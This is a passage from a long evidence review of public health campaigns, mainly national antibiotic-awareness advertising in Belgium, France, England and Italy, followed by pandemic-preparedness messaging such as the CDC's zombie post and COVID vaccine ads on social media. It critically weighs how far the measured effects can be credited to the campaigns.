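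Antibiotics also became much cheaper as generic versions came on the market. Belgian spending on them fell by 65.3% between 1999–2000 and 2017–18. Doses fell by 12.8%, which would have produced only a fifth of that drop in spending if the price per dose had stayed the same. Crediting the campaigns with the whole drop therefore greatly overstates how much they saved.

The French program cost €500 million over six years, according to Huttner and Harbarth. That is about €1.30 per person a year, compared with 4 cents in Belgium. They advise caution with these costs without more detailed cost-benefit analyses, but report that France saved more on antibiotics than it spent on the public campaign.

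### Was it the advertising?

Both campaigns were nationwide, so there was no unexposed region for comparison. Sabuncu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the French campaign caused the fall. They mention other possible causes, including campaigns in neighboring countries, local projects, and drug companies having few new antibiotics to promote. A new vaccine against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, could also have reduced prescriptions, but it came into wide use only at the end of 2006.

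Weaker drug promotion should have reduced prescriptions all year, but they showed no clear change in summer, when the campaign was not running. This makes weaker promotion a less likely explanation. Guidelines and throat tests are harder to rule out. They also matter most in winter, so the seasonal pattern can't separate the effect of advertising from that of the work with doctors.

The researchers also could not tell whether doctors prescribed less at each visit or saw fewer patients, though both probably happened. Among French children, visits to general practitioners fell by about 26% between 2001 and 2010, while antibiotic prescriptions roughly halved. If the two figures cover the same children, prescriptions per visit fell by about a third. The campaign may have caused some of the fall in visits by persuading parents that they did not need to take a child with a cold to the doctor.

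Huttner and Harbarth think the campaign probably reduced prescriptions, but they point out that the study contains no evidence on whether the public or doctors noticed it or learned anything from it. They also compare France with other countries. Sweden reduced antibiotic use through its health system, without a public campaign. Its sales fell by 20% between 1995 and 2004, although they were already among the lowest in Europe. Campaigns in Greece, Spain, England and Australia had no major effect on prescriptions.

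Coenen and colleagues, two of whom worked for the committee that ran the Belgian campaigns, argue that advertising most likely did the most to reduce the quantity of antibiotics used, while only work with doctors could improve the choice of drug. The timing gives them some support, because Belgian doctors first received feedback on their own prescribing in 2003, more than two years after the first campaign began and sales fell by 6.5%. However, the first campaign also included letters and materials for doctors.

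The later Belgian falls are harder to attribute to advertising. The authorities sent general practitioners three rounds of feedback and invited them to discuss it with colleagues. They also made a fee increase for doctors conditional on proof of these discussions and a clear downward trend in prescribing. This financial incentive might have reduced prescribing even without television spots.

Tulkens concludes from the flat trend in doses that the campaigns were ineffective. In this account, people like the message when they are healthy but still want an antibiotic when they are ill. Doctors who are unsure of the diagnosis and paid by the visit find it hard to refuse, particularly when the patient can go to another doctor. This plausibly explains why advertising might fail, but the poster has no comparison group either. Tulkens also argues that falling prices tended to increase consumption.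 If so, use might have risen without the campaigns, and a flat trend could mean that they worked.

Advertising and work with doctors may also strengthen each other. Suppose doctors prescribe antibiotics to 40 of every 100 patients with colds. Advertising alone lowers this to 36, because fewer patients ask, and training alone also lowers it to 36. Together they lower it to 26, because trained doctors now see patients who no longer expect a prescription. The whole program prevents 14 prescriptions, but each part would prevent only 4 by itself, and the other 6 depend on having both. Sabuncu and colleagues believe that the French program succeeded for this reason. Testing it would take four groups of towns, with advertising, training, both or neither, and neither country had them. (In England and northern Italy, researchers did have comparison regions for their campaigns.)

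### After the first years

Antibiotic use in France fell mainly in the early 2000s. *Knowledge of recommended antibiotic treatments for community-acquired infections in general medical practice*, a survey of French doctors, summarizes the trend as an 18.9% fall from 2000 to 2004, then no change until 2010. It also reports an 8.6% rise from 2011 to 2020, which is hard to reconcile with other data. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, gives 22.7 daily doses per 1,000 people per day in 2009 and 22.5 in 2018. In 2020 the pandemic cut prescriptions by 18.2%, according to *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescriptions in France*.

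Prescription counts are better evidence of lasting change than doses. From 2007 to 2010, winter prescriptions stayed 25 to 27% below the pre-campaign level. The drop among young children is still visible. In the winter half of 2001–02 alone, doctors wrote 193 prescriptions for every 100 children under 6. In all of 2024, they wrote 133 for every 100 children under 5, according to *Semaine mondiale de sensibilisation à la résistance aux antimicrobiens* (2025), from the French medicines agency, ANSM. Prescriptions to people over 60 hardly changed during the campaign's first eight winters, and prescriptions to older people rose in 2024.

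That year total prescriptions rose by 4.8%, to more than 860 per 1,000 people, according to Santé publique France's *Antibiotic prescriptions and consumption in the outpatient sector are on the rise*. France became the second-highest user of antibiotics in Europe, up from fifth in 2023. It was also off the downward path toward its target of fewer than 650 prescriptions per 1,000 people by 2027, which Santé publique France's *Antibiotic Prescriptions in Private Practice* (2025) sets out.

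*Antibiotiques en France* (Ahanto, 2026) reports that prescriptions then fell by 13.9% in 2025, to 740.9 per 1,000. A further fall of about 12% would meet the target. The insurer relaunched the old slogan with an added "vraiment" ("really") in November 2026, too late to have caused the 2025 fall. Meanwhile, resistance in hospitals was rising.

What's Up Doc's *« Les antibiotiques, c'est vraiment pas automatique »* (2026) reports that nearly half of French people still think antibiotics can treat flu. People can evidently know a famous slogan for more than twenty years without learning which illnesses it refers to. A new campaign tries to explain when and why antibiotics are necessary, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *« Les antibiotiques, c’est pas automatique »*.

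Belgium campaigned for longer without a break, but its antibiotic use, measured in doses, still fell little after the first years. Progress was greater among children. *Using Belgian pharmacy dispensing data to assess antibiotic use for children* found that packages per child fell by 35.5% between 2010 and 2019. The steepest fall came in 2017, when, according to Tulkens, patients' share of the price rose from about 25% to 77%, so parents may have responded to the cost as well as to the advertising. After the pandemic, The Brussels Times' *Urgent action on antimicrobial resistance needed in the EU* reported that Belgian use was again above its 2019 level, though below its 2016 level, and that the country compared badly with other EU members.

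Few European countries are making good progress on antibiotic use. ECDC found that average use in the EU, including hospitals, was 2% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although governments have agreed to cut it by 20% by 2030. France's target is a 27% cut. The choice of drug has also become worse on average. Between 2020 and 2024, use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria, rose outside hospitals relative to use of narrower ones. Belgium and France were among only seven countries where this ratio fell significantly. Coenen and colleagues had expected work with doctors to produce this kind of improvement.

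## Antibiotic campaigns in England and northern Italy

In England in 2008 and northern Italy in 2011, researchers followed a comparison area. The effects they found were much smaller than the falls in antibiotic use reported in France and Belgium. Every region of those two countries had a campaign, so nobody knows how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

### England, 2008: posters that few people noticed

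England's 2008 campaign used posters, magazine and newspaper advertisements, and a leaflet for patients. One poster showed a hand full of antibiotics and said none of them would cure a cold. McNulty and colleagues surveyed about 1,700 adults in England in January 2008, before the campaign, and another 1,700 a year later. For comparison, they surveyed 182 people in Scotland before the campaign and 123 after it. They published the results in 2010 as *The English antibiotic awareness campaigns*.

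Before the campaign started, 19.2% of people said they recalled at least one of the three posters, perhaps because they confused them with earlier health posters. The share later rose to 23.7%. The leaflet did even worse, since 5.2% of people in England recalled it, compared with 6% in Scotland.

The table gives the main results as reported in a review by Ekezie, Gogoi and colleagues (2026), *Community-based interventions for management of antimicrobial resistance in Europe*. The margins are rough calculations from the sample sizes.

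| Belief or behavior | England | Scotland | England's change minus Scotland's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought antibiotics work on most coughs and colds | 40% → 37% | 40% → 44% | −7 ± 12 |
| Had asked a doctor or nurse for antibiotics in the past year | 28% → 29% | 26% → 34% | −7 ± 11 |
| Reported an antibiotic prescription | 34% → 35% | 29% → 35% | −5 ± 11 |

All three differences favor the campaign, but mainly because answers in Scotland got worse, and the second Scottish survey had just 123 people. Answers in England hardly changed. McNulty and colleagues concluded there was little evidence that the campaign had worked, but their comparison group was too small to rule out a useful effect.

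A large effect was unlikely because few people noticed the posters, with recall rising by 4.5 percentage points. If the posters had changed the minds of a third of that additional 4.5%, national opinion would have moved by 1.5 points, but two surveys of 1,700 people can reliably detect only a change of about 5 points.

Better knowledge might not have reduced antibiotic use either. An earlier survey, *Don't wear me out* (2007), found no simple relationship between knowing more about antibiotics and using them more prudently. McNulty and colleagues recommended checking whether future materials were visible, and reaching patients in waiting rooms and through their doctors.

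### Northern Italy: what a comparison area changes

The Italian campaign ran in some northern provinces in 2011 and 2012, with neighboring provinces as the comparison. Doctors and pharmacists helped design it, and local media carried its messages, mainly about respiratory infections. Formoso and colleagues published the results in the *BMJ* in 2013. They did not choose the provinces at random, but they measured prescriptions rather than relying on self-reports.

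Both areas started at 22.7 daily doses per 1,000 people per day. Use fell to 20.0 in the campaign area (11.9%) and to 21.0 in the comparison area (7.4%). The researchers estimated that the campaign reduced use by 4.3%. A 2024 rapid review, *Assessment of global antimicrobial resistance campaigns conducted to improve public awareness*, reports an uncertainty range of 1.5% to 7.1%.

Without the comparison area, an evaluator would have credited the campaign with the whole 11.9%, nearly three times its estimated effect. The spending figures would have been even more misleading. Spending on antibiotics fell by 25.1% in the campaign area but also by 21.8% in the comparison area, so most of the savings had nothing to do with the advertising. Some researchers credit the Belgian campaigns with large savings, but those estimates have no comparison area.

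The campaign's planners wrote in *Doctors and local media* (2011) that it might reduce prescribing by less than 5%, and that this would still save almost twice what the campaign cost. The estimated reduction of 4.3% fits that forecast and amounts to about one dose a day for every 1,000 people. Few patients or doctors would notice such a small change, but it is worth the campaign's low cost.

How the campaign achieved this is much less clear. People in the two areas were about equally likely to recall its slogans and pictures, and in both areas their knowledge and attitudes moved away from its messages. The survey of the public covered about 600 people, so if half lived in each area, it could have missed a difference of several percentage points. But it provides no evidence that the campaign worked by teaching patients not to ask for antibiotics.

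A more likely explanation is that the campaign influenced doctors directly. The planners addressed the public but measured doctors' prescribing, because they expected patients to influence doctors who had helped to design the campaign. Doctors who have worked on a campaign may also prescribe less because it has made them think about the subject, or because a poster on the wall makes it easier to refuse antibiotics. A survey of patients would not detect these effects on doctors.

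The campaign may not have caused the difference. The two areas started with identical rates, which makes the comparison more convincing. But antibiotic use also fell by 7.4% in the comparison area, so something else was reducing prescriptions across the region. That influence may have been slightly stronger in the campaign area. Doctors who agreed to help with the campaign may also have been more willing to change than doctors elsewhere.

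### Keep Antibiotics Working, 2017 to 2019

England's next major campaign, "Keep Antibiotics Working", used television. It ran for about three months in each of three winters, after a pilot on regional television in northern England. It also used radio, press, social media, posters and leaflets, and gave doctors pads of advice sheets to hand out instead of prescriptions. People who searched online for information on colds and flu saw an advertisement that directed them to a pharmacy. The budgets for the three winters totalled £6.5 million, or about 4 pence per person a year, similar to what Belgium spent.

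*Assessing the impact of a national social marketing campaign for antimicrobial resistance* (Gilham, Casale and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of about 1,000 adults before and after each winter's advertising. The study had no comparison region. Most of the researchers worked for government health bodies, and one worked for the company that carried out the surveys.

| | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 2019–20 |
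|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £3 million | £2 million | £1.5 million |
| News items about the campaign | 769 | 283 | 94 |
| Recalled any publicity about resistance, without a prompt | 13% → 34% | 15% → 24% | 17% → 25% |
| "Antibiotics will stop working for you if taken for the wrong things" | 69% → 76% | 77% → 77% | 79% → 78% |
| Unlikely to ask their doctor for antibiotics | 73% → 78% | 75% → 75% | 72% → 72% |
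| Knew that antibiotics are not a treatment for colds | 68% → 68% | 70% → 66% | 65% → 61% |
| Knew that antibiotics are not a treatment for flu | 56% → 56% | 56% → 53% | 55% → 48% |

When interviewers showed people the campaign materials, 68% recognized them in 2018 and 74% in 2019. In the campaign's two main target groups, recognition in 2019 was 83% among mothers of children aged 16 or under, but only 72% among adults over 50. Far fewer people remembered any publicity about antibiotic resistance without a prompt, and most of each winter's gain in recall had disappeared by the following autumn.

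People retained what they learned in the first winter for longer than they remembered the advertising. The share who agreed that antibiotics stop working if taken for the wrong things rose by 7 percentage points and stayed there for two years. Later advertising barely raised this share, although people became more certain of the answer. The share who were concerned about resistance for their own sake rose from 39% to 50% over the three years.

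After the first winter, the share of people who said they were unlikely to ask for antibiotics rose by 5 percentage points, and by nearly 10 among parents answering about their children. Both gains had mostly or completely disappeared by the end, even though people had become more worried about resistance and better informed about one of its causes. However, the share of people who had been ill and did not expect antibiotics from their doctor rose late in the campaign, from 12.7% in 2018 to 16.8% in 2019.

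Gilham and colleagues suggest that the halved budget and some audience fatigue may explain why progress stopped. The share of people fed up with this type of advertising rose only from 14% to 18%, so fatigue is probably the smaller factor. Free news coverage fell by 88%, much more than the budget, since a campaign is less newsworthy by its third year and has to pay for nearly all its exposure.

The most worrying result is that fewer people knew at the end than at the start that antibiotics don't treat colds or flu, although this was one of the campaign's main messages. The declines of about 7 points are too large to be sampling error alone. Most of the drop happened between the surveys before and after the second and third winters' advertising, rather than in the months between campaigns. There was no such fall in the first winter, which counts against the explanation that people answer differently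 in midwinter, when many are ill. The researchers suspect that the advertisements did not make clear which illnesses antibiotics can treat. Viewers may have learned that taking antibiotics for "the wrong things" is dangerous without learning that a cold is one of them.

About nine in ten family doctors who had noticed the campaign agreed that it helped them refuse unnecessary antibiotics. In 2017, 98.9% of doctors who knew of the campaign were confident that they could say no to most patients, compared with 92.4% of other doctors. But doctors who notice such a campaign may already care more about the subject, and by 2019 the figures were 93% for doctors who had noticed it and 95% for those who had not. That year, 44% of doctors said that patients still frequently asked for antibiotics they did not need.

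Antibiotic prescribing in England fell by about 15% between 2017 and 2021, from 18.8 daily doses per 1,000 people to 15.9. Gilham and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how much of the fall the campaign caused, because the pandemic kept people away from doctors. Other measures also ran at the same time. *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* describes letters that the Chief Medical Officer sent to doctors at high-prescribing practices in November 2018, to coincide with the advertising. Some told doctors that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in England.

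The long-run falls in antibiotic use in Belgium and France, which the researchers cite in support of such campaigns, are weak evidence that the campaigns worked. In the Italian trial, use fell by 7% in a few months in places with no campaign. Knowledge can also improve without a campaign. *Public knowledge and attitudes towards antibiotic use across England* found that knowledge rose during the pandemic, after Keep Antibiotics Working had ended. The share of people who thought antibiotics would always work when they needed them fell by 4%.

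The health authorities in England could have measured the effect more reliably by advertising in some regions a year before the others and comparing prescriptions. The pilot had already used regional television, so this was feasible. The difference between regions in 2017–18, before the pandemic, would have been better evidence of the effect than six national surveys.

### What the reviews add

*Communication interventions to promote the public's awareness of antibiotics* (Burstein, Trajano and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 American programs described in 34 articles. The study designs were unusually good for this field, with 14 randomized trials and 14 other studies that had a comparison group. Of the 22 programs that measured prescribing, 73% reported a reduction. Seven of those 22 were tested in randomized trials, and five of the seven did better than the control group, although in one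 of the five antibiotic use still rose, only more slowly.

The controlled studies also show how much antibiotic use fell without a program.

| Program | Fall with the program | Fall without it | Share of the fall that also occurred without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Italy, 2011–12, all ages | 11.9% | 7.4% | 62% |
| Massachusetts, 2000–03, ages 2 and 3 | 14.5% | 10.3% | 71% |
| Massachusetts, 2000–03, ages 4 to 6 | 9.3% | 2.5% | 27% |
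| Knox County, Tennessee, 1997–98, under 15 | 19% | 8% | 42% |

The share ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. If it was similar in France, the program there caused a reduction of between 8% and 19% rather than the estimated 26.5%. This is only a guide to how wrong an uncontrolled estimate might be, because the American programs ran while doctors nationwide were prescribing fewer antibiotics to children, whereas French use had been flat before the campaign.

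Almost all the successful American programs also trained doctors, gave them guidelines or told them how much they prescribed. Programs that addressed only patients increased knowledge, but none was shown to reduce prescribing. Burstein and colleagues say it is unclear whether work with doctors is essential, because few studies tested the work with doctors and the work with patients separately. A campaign in Denver in 2002 and 2003 came closest to advertising alone. It used paid outdoor advertising and sent doctors little more than postcards, office materials and stethoscope clips. Antibiotic dispensing fell by 8.8%, and the reviewers count the campaign as a success relative to the comparison area.

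Lower antibiotic use does not guarantee less resistance. Three of the American programs aimed to reduce resistance in pneumococcus, and none succeeded. Resistance can take years to respond to a change in prescribing, and resistant bacteria arrive from other places, so a local program that lasts a year or two has little chance of showing a reduction.

The 2024 rapid review, *Assessment of global antimicrobial resistance campaigns conducted to improve public awareness*, covered 41 studies of 30 campaigns and smaller programs worldwide. Only seven studies had a robust design. Fourteen campaigns improved the main outcome measured, and ten of these focused on a specific kind of illness, usually respiratory infections. Seven used mass media, often television, and several also worked with doctors. Longer campaigns were not clearly more successful.

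The features that successful campaigns share are weak evidence of why they succeeded, because unsuccessful campaigns may have had the same features. For example, England's 2008 posters were also about colds. A program in Greece gave parents two-hour sessions with local health workers and made little use of the media, and antibiotic use there followed the trend in the comparison regions. Reviewers would need to know how often each feature occurs in unsuccessful campaigns, which are harder to find. Gilham and colleagues note that evaluations of national campaigns often go unpublished.

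Ekezie and colleagues reviewed 49 European studies, most of which reported better knowledge or less antibiotic use. Their table seems to list the Italian trial twice, with the same figures but different first authors and quality ratings (medium and low). This doesn't change their overall picture, but such errors make a count of positive studies less reliable. A review of English policy, *A systematic review of national interventions and policies to optimize antibiotic use*, however, found only weak evidence for awareness campaigns, mostly from small surveys and website statistics that weren't linked to behavior or prescribing.

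Few studies in these reviews measured effects again later. In one British trial that did, 479 people either watched a short animated film about antibiotics or did not. Those who saw it agreed more strongly than the others that antibiotics kill helpful bacteria, by 0.67 points on the rating scale. Six weeks later, the difference between the groups was 0.25 points, 37% of its original size. More than half of this decrease occurred because the comparison group had moved toward the right answer without seeing the film, perhaps because the questionnaire made them curious.

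### Public knowledge after years of campaigns

Health organizations have promoted an annual awareness week and national campaigns for years, yet many people still don't know what antibiotics do. In *Global and regional knowledge of antibiotic use and resistance*, Auta, Adewuyi and colleagues combined surveys of the general public. According to ContagionLive's *Public Education Strategies Could Aid Antibiotic Stewardship* (2025), the review covered 227 studies in 98 countries. About 73% of people knew that antibiotics work against bacteria, but only 42% knew that they do not work against viruses (50% in Europe and Central Asia and 62% in North America).

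A similar review in 2015 found that 54% of people wrongly believed antibiotics could treat colds and flu or other viral illnesses. Auta and colleagues conclude that public understanding has not changed since then. The two reviews drew on different countries and questions, so comparing them could miss a modest improvement. The reviews also don't measure the effect of campaigns, because many of the people surveyed had probably never come across one. Still, they make it hard to argue that a decade of awareness-raising has greatly improved public knowledge.

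People seem to learn the warning more easily than the facts behind it. In the same review, 72.5% knew that unnecessary use of antibiotics contributes to resistance, 30 percentage points more than the share who knew that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Someone who knows only the first fact may want to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and still expect them for flu.

### When raising awareness has other effects

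Awareness campaigns can also change behavior in unwanted ways. Haenssgen, Xayavong and colleagues (2018) looked for such effects in two villages in southern Laos in *The Consequences of AMR Education and Awareness Raising*. They invited about 30 well-known people in each village to half a day of games and role-play about medicines and drug resistance. They interviewed nearly every adult in the villages before and after the event, and compared 58 participants with 208 villagers who had only talked about it and 864 who had no contact with it.

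The organizers hoped that participants would pass the message on, and more than 90% did talk to other villagers. But those villagers mostly remembered that an entertaining event had taken place. Only about 35 of the 208 (17%) recalled any of its medical content, and they were somewhat richer and had two more years of schooling than the rest. The message therefore reached fewer people through conversation than through the event itself, and it missed those who were hardest to reach.

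Participants became more aware of drug resistance, but their attitudes changed little. The evidence on behavior was limited, because it came only from people who had recently been ill, and the results were mixed. Participants may have got more antibiotics from clinics and other official providers. The event had told them to use antibiotics only on a health worker's advice, so some villagers may have gone to a clinic instead of a grocery shop and come home with more antibiotics than before. The numbers are too small to establish this, and a village event differs from an advertising campaign, but the same thing could happen wherever a campaign sends people to doctors who prescribe freely.

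Campaigns can also stigmatize people. Haenssgen and colleagues cite leaflets in Denmark that advised pig farm workers not to have sex or see anybody.

Frightening messages may work better when they include advice. Ekezie and colleagues summarize an experiment that randomly assigned 4,000 people in Britain to one of three messages about antibiotic resistance. Of those who saw a message that was only frightening, 42% said they would be less likely to ask for antibiotics. When the message also told people what they could do themselves, the figure was 53% with mild fear and 55% with strong fear. Between 8% and 10% in each group said they would be more likely to ask. The experiment had no group that saw no message, so we can't tell whether these people were reacting against the message or answering carelessly.

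### A term that people don't know

Experts and official campaigns often use the term "antimicrobial resistance", which covers resistance in viruses, fungi and parasites as well as bacteria. Much of the public has never heard it. After three winters of Keep Antibiotics Working, 40.5% of people in England said the term was new to them, compared with 7.6% for "antibiotic resistance". In Canada, *Mapping antimicrobial resistance awareness in Canada* found that 41% of people knew it, making it the least known of the related terms in the survey.

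The more familiar phrase causes a different misunderstanding because it leaves out what becomes resistant. In the Canadian survey, 58% of people thought the patient's body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant to antibiotics. *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics* (Shields, Epton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from wealthy countries and also found that people commonly misunderstood what resistance is.

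This mistake matters for a campaign about a long-term, shared risk, because people who think their own body becomes resistant may conclude that only heavy users of antibiotics are in danger. They would have no reason to worry about catching resistant bacteria from someone else, or about how their own prescriptions affect others. The mistake also makes some survey results harder to interpret. In England, knowledge improved most on the statement that antibiotics "will stop working for you". People with the wrong idea about resistance would also agree with that statement, so part of the gain may not reflect better understanding.

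Translation can make the problem worse. One common Lao expression for drug resistance, *lueng yah*, means becoming "used to" a medicine, as a body might. The more technical term, *due yah*, means "stubborn" to medicine, but fewer people know it. *Antibiotic knowledge, attitudes and practices* found that 88% of villagers in rural Chiang Rai, in northern Thailand, used local expressions such as "anti-inflammatory medicine" for antibiotics. Many viewers there might not know that an advertisement warning against "antibiotics" was about a medicine they already take.

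## Pandemic preparedness: zombies, vaccine advertising and appeals for funding

Preparing for a pandemic takes time or money now, for an emergency that no one can date, whereas a patient loses nothing by refusing an unneeded antibiotic. Households can store food and agree on a plan, and governments can pay for laboratories, stockpiles and vaccine research. Before COVID-19, researchers had rarely tested how to persuade people to make or support such preparations. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, a review of studies that tested such messages, lists only two on pandemic influenza, both from 2008. One covered 1,166 Australians, and the other covered a class of 35 girls at a Canadian private school.

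### The CDC's zombie post

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a social media campaign every year to prepare Americans for natural disasters and other emergencies. The campaign usually attracts "little more than a yawn", according to *Zombies Gone Viral*, a case study of the 2011 campaign. But when staff asked on Twitter what people were prepared for, some answered "zombies", CDC communication specialist Maggie Silver said in her presentation *Going Viral* (Silver, 2012).

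On May 16, 2011, CDC official Ali Khan published *Preparedness 101*, a blog post on how to survive a zombie apocalypse (Khan, 2011). It advised readers to pack a kit and choose two family meeting places, one close to home and one farther away, which would also help in a real emergency. The agency wanted to publicize the start of hurricane season on June 1, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zombie apocalypse CDC campaign crashes website*. Traffic to the blog rose from fewer than 80 page views an hour to more than 30,000, and the servers crashed.

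| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated audience of the news coverage, first week | 3.6 billion |
| Page views of the blog, first week | 2.3 million |
| Page views of the CDC's emergency website, first three weeks | 140,000 |
| Clicks on the campaign's web badges | 36,578 |
| People who packed a kit or made a plan | Not measured |

Silver puts the cost at $87 and the marketing value of the coverage at $3.4 million. The $87 almost certainly excludes staff pay. The audience figure of 3.6 billion is even less reliable, since that was about half the world's population in 2011. It probably adds up the audiences of more than 3,000 articles and broadcasts, counting many people repeatedly.

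The page views are better evidence that people noticed, but few readers seem to have gone on to the emergency website, which had more information on how to prepare. It got only about six page views for every 100 on the blog, and some of those may have been of a copy of the zombie post that the agency put there. Even so, traffic to the site was 12 times as high as in 2010.

Whether the campaign succeeded depends on its aims. Silver lists these as raising awareness, attracting new audiences and keeping costs low, and the campaign did well on all three. But Kruvand and Bryant (2015), in *Zombie Apocalypse*, say it also aimed to get young people to put together an emergency kit and a plan.

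### Whether the joke made people prepare

Julia Fraustino and Liang Ma tested the zombie post against a serious version in *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015). They randomly assigned 232 college students to read about zombies or natural disasters, in a social media format or a traditional one. Apart from the zombies, the text was the same. Students who read the zombie version reported weaker intentions to get a kit, make a plan, be prepared and look for more information. The format made no difference, according to the publisher's press release, *Walking dead gone viral* (Cision). Fraustino and Ma think joking about a disaster makes it seem less important.

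With about 116 students reading each version, a difference has to reach roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The measured gap was therefore at least about that large, though it may be exaggerated, as in other small studies.

*Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015), a National Communication Association article about the study, suggests that seeing the campaign may have reduced some young people's intentions to prepare. The experiment can't show this, because every student read either the zombie post or the serious version, so there was no group without a message for comparison. The zombie post may have made readers more likely to prepare than no message would have, but by less than the serious version did.

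The difference matters because the post reached so many people. A typical post on the blog got 1,000 to 3,000 views a month, while the zombie post got 2.3 million in a week. It would have led more people to prepare than a typical post even if it had been a hundredth as persuasive to each reader. But if it put readers off preparing, its popularity increased the damage.

Kruvand and Bryant also compared undergraduates who had seen the zombie material with others who had seen the CDC's traditional material. The two groups did not differ significantly on a survey about preparedness, according to Carolina Angles' *Zombie Preparedness* (2017). The other student experiment found the zombies less persuasive than ordinary advice.

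Research on other funny health messages fits this pattern. *Humor in Social Media Health Communication* (Hu, Ngai and Koon, 2026) reviewed 32 studies. Of the 19 that looked at audience engagement, such as views, likes or shares, 18 found that humor increased it. Only two studies found a direct effect on people's intentions, one to look for health information and the other to buy healthy food. In one set of focus groups, people preferred funny posts that also gave them a way to find out more. Humor may therefore be most useful for getting people to a serious message.

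The severity of the emergency may matter too. *Using Humor to Promote Social Distancing on Tiktok During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that a funny message helped when the crisis was mild but reduced protective action when it was severe. This doesn't explain Fraustino and Ma's result, since their students were not in a disaster.

Officials elsewhere copied the idea without waiting for better evidence. Starting in 2014, the governor of Kansas declared each October "Zombie Preparedness Month", and the Illinois House of Representatives passed a similar resolution in 2017.

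### Vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram

In 2021, people were living through a pandemic, and COVID-19 vaccine advertisers could ask them for one specific action. If it was hard to persuade people with advertising even then, it should be harder when the pandemic has not started.

In *Digital public health interventions at scale*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023) pooled 819 randomized experiments that 174 health organizations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. Just before an advertisement was due to appear, the platform randomly assigned the user to a group that saw it or a group that did not. It later asked some people in both groups a question about the vaccines.

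The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. On average, they raised the share of favorable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. If the effect was the same among everyone reached, the campaigns influenced about 11.6 million people, at a cost of $3.41 each. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Question | Change, in points | 95% range | Cost per person influenced |
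|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know where people can get a vaccine? | +1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | $0.77 |
| Would people whose opinion you value approve? | +0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | $1.00 |
| Is the vaccine safe? | +0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | $3.20 |
| Is it effective? | +0.5 | −0.1 to 1.0 | $2.43 |
| Is it important? | +0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | $2.41 |
| Is the advertiser a trustworthy source? | +0.1 | −0.4 to 0.7 | $11.69 |
| How likely are you to get vaccinated? | +0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | $17.14 |
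| All questions | +0.55 | 0.4 to 0.7 | $3.41 |

The advertisements most improved people's knowledge of where to get vaccinated and had no detectable effect on their willingness to do so. But only 40 of the experiments measured willingness, so the true effect could be as large as the overall average.

Athey and colleagues also estimate a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination. They found that US counties had about 0.6 more vaccinated people for each additional favorable answer, and they divided the $3.41 cost per favorable answer by 0.6. But the $3.41 includes people who only learned where to get a vaccine and may not want one. The same calculation with the cost per person who became willing to get vaccinated gives about $29 per vaccination, and the campaigns may have produced no vaccinations at all. Even $29 would be less than the estimated $49 to $68 per additional vaccination for Ohio's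 vaccine lottery, or the roughly $400 for another program.

The analysis includes nearly every relevant experiment on the two platforms, so advertisers could not leave out their failures. But people in the advertising group got a survey only if they hadn't scrolled past the advertisement, which could make the two groups differ. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and predicted behavior on the platform. One of them was an employee of Meta, which owns both platforms. Another was a contractor whom Meta paid for this project, and Athey had consulted for the company and received research money from it.

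Few of the organizations could have learned much from their own results. The average experiment had 1,861 survey responses, enough to reliably detect only a change of at least about 6 points, ten times the average effect. At a lenient 10% significance level, 99 of the 819 experiments showed a difference, and chance alone would produce about 82, so an organization that expanded its campaign after a "significant" result was usually responding to chance.

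Vaccine beliefs also seem harder to change than opinions about products. In an earlier analysis of 2,892 experiments with online advertisements, intention to buy rose by about 10% of its baseline, whereas the vaccine advertising raised favorable answers about the vaccines by about 1% of their baseline.

People can remember an advertisement without changing their minds. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* analyzed five large campaigns that used the same kind of experiment. One raised recall of the advertising by 11.6 points. Across the campaigns, belief that vaccination was important rose by at most 3.2 points, and belief that the vaccines were safe rose by at most 2.5. Worry about side effects did not change significantly.

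In one campaign, doctors and nurses asked Facebook users to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* used mobile phone location data to compare counties that researchers had randomly assigned to heavy or light advertising. In the three days before each holiday, the distance people traveled fell by about 1 percentage point more in the counties with heavy advertising. The share who left home on the holiday itself did not measurably change.

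### Donald Trump's endorsement on YouTube

Larsen and colleagues tested Trump's endorsement of the vaccine by counting vaccinations instead of survey answers. Like New Climate Voices, which chose conservatives, they chose a messenger the audience trusted. In their survey in August and September 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for the scientific community's.

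The researchers started with 2,168 counties that each had fewer than a million residents and a full vaccination rate below 50%. They randomly assigned half of these counties to get the advertisement from October 14 to 31. YouTube users had to watch the first five seconds, long enough to hear a news anchor report that Trump wanted all Americans vaccinated. Google's software placed the video where it predicted people would keep watching, most often on the Fox News channel. The average viewer saw it about twice.

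The estimated gain of about one vaccination per dollar seems implausibly high. It implies 104,036 extra vaccinations, or 1.7% of the 6.1 million people who saw the video, many of whom must have been vaccinated already. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, campaigns moved the average survey answer by only a third as much, and willingness to get vaccinated by a seventeenth as much. Trump may have been an unusually good messenger for this audience, but getting people to a clinic should be harder than changing a survey answer.

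The timing makes the estimate even more surprising. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* reports that text-message reminders worked early in the vaccination drive but seemed to have no significant effect later. By October 2021, most people who only needed a reminder had probably had their shot.

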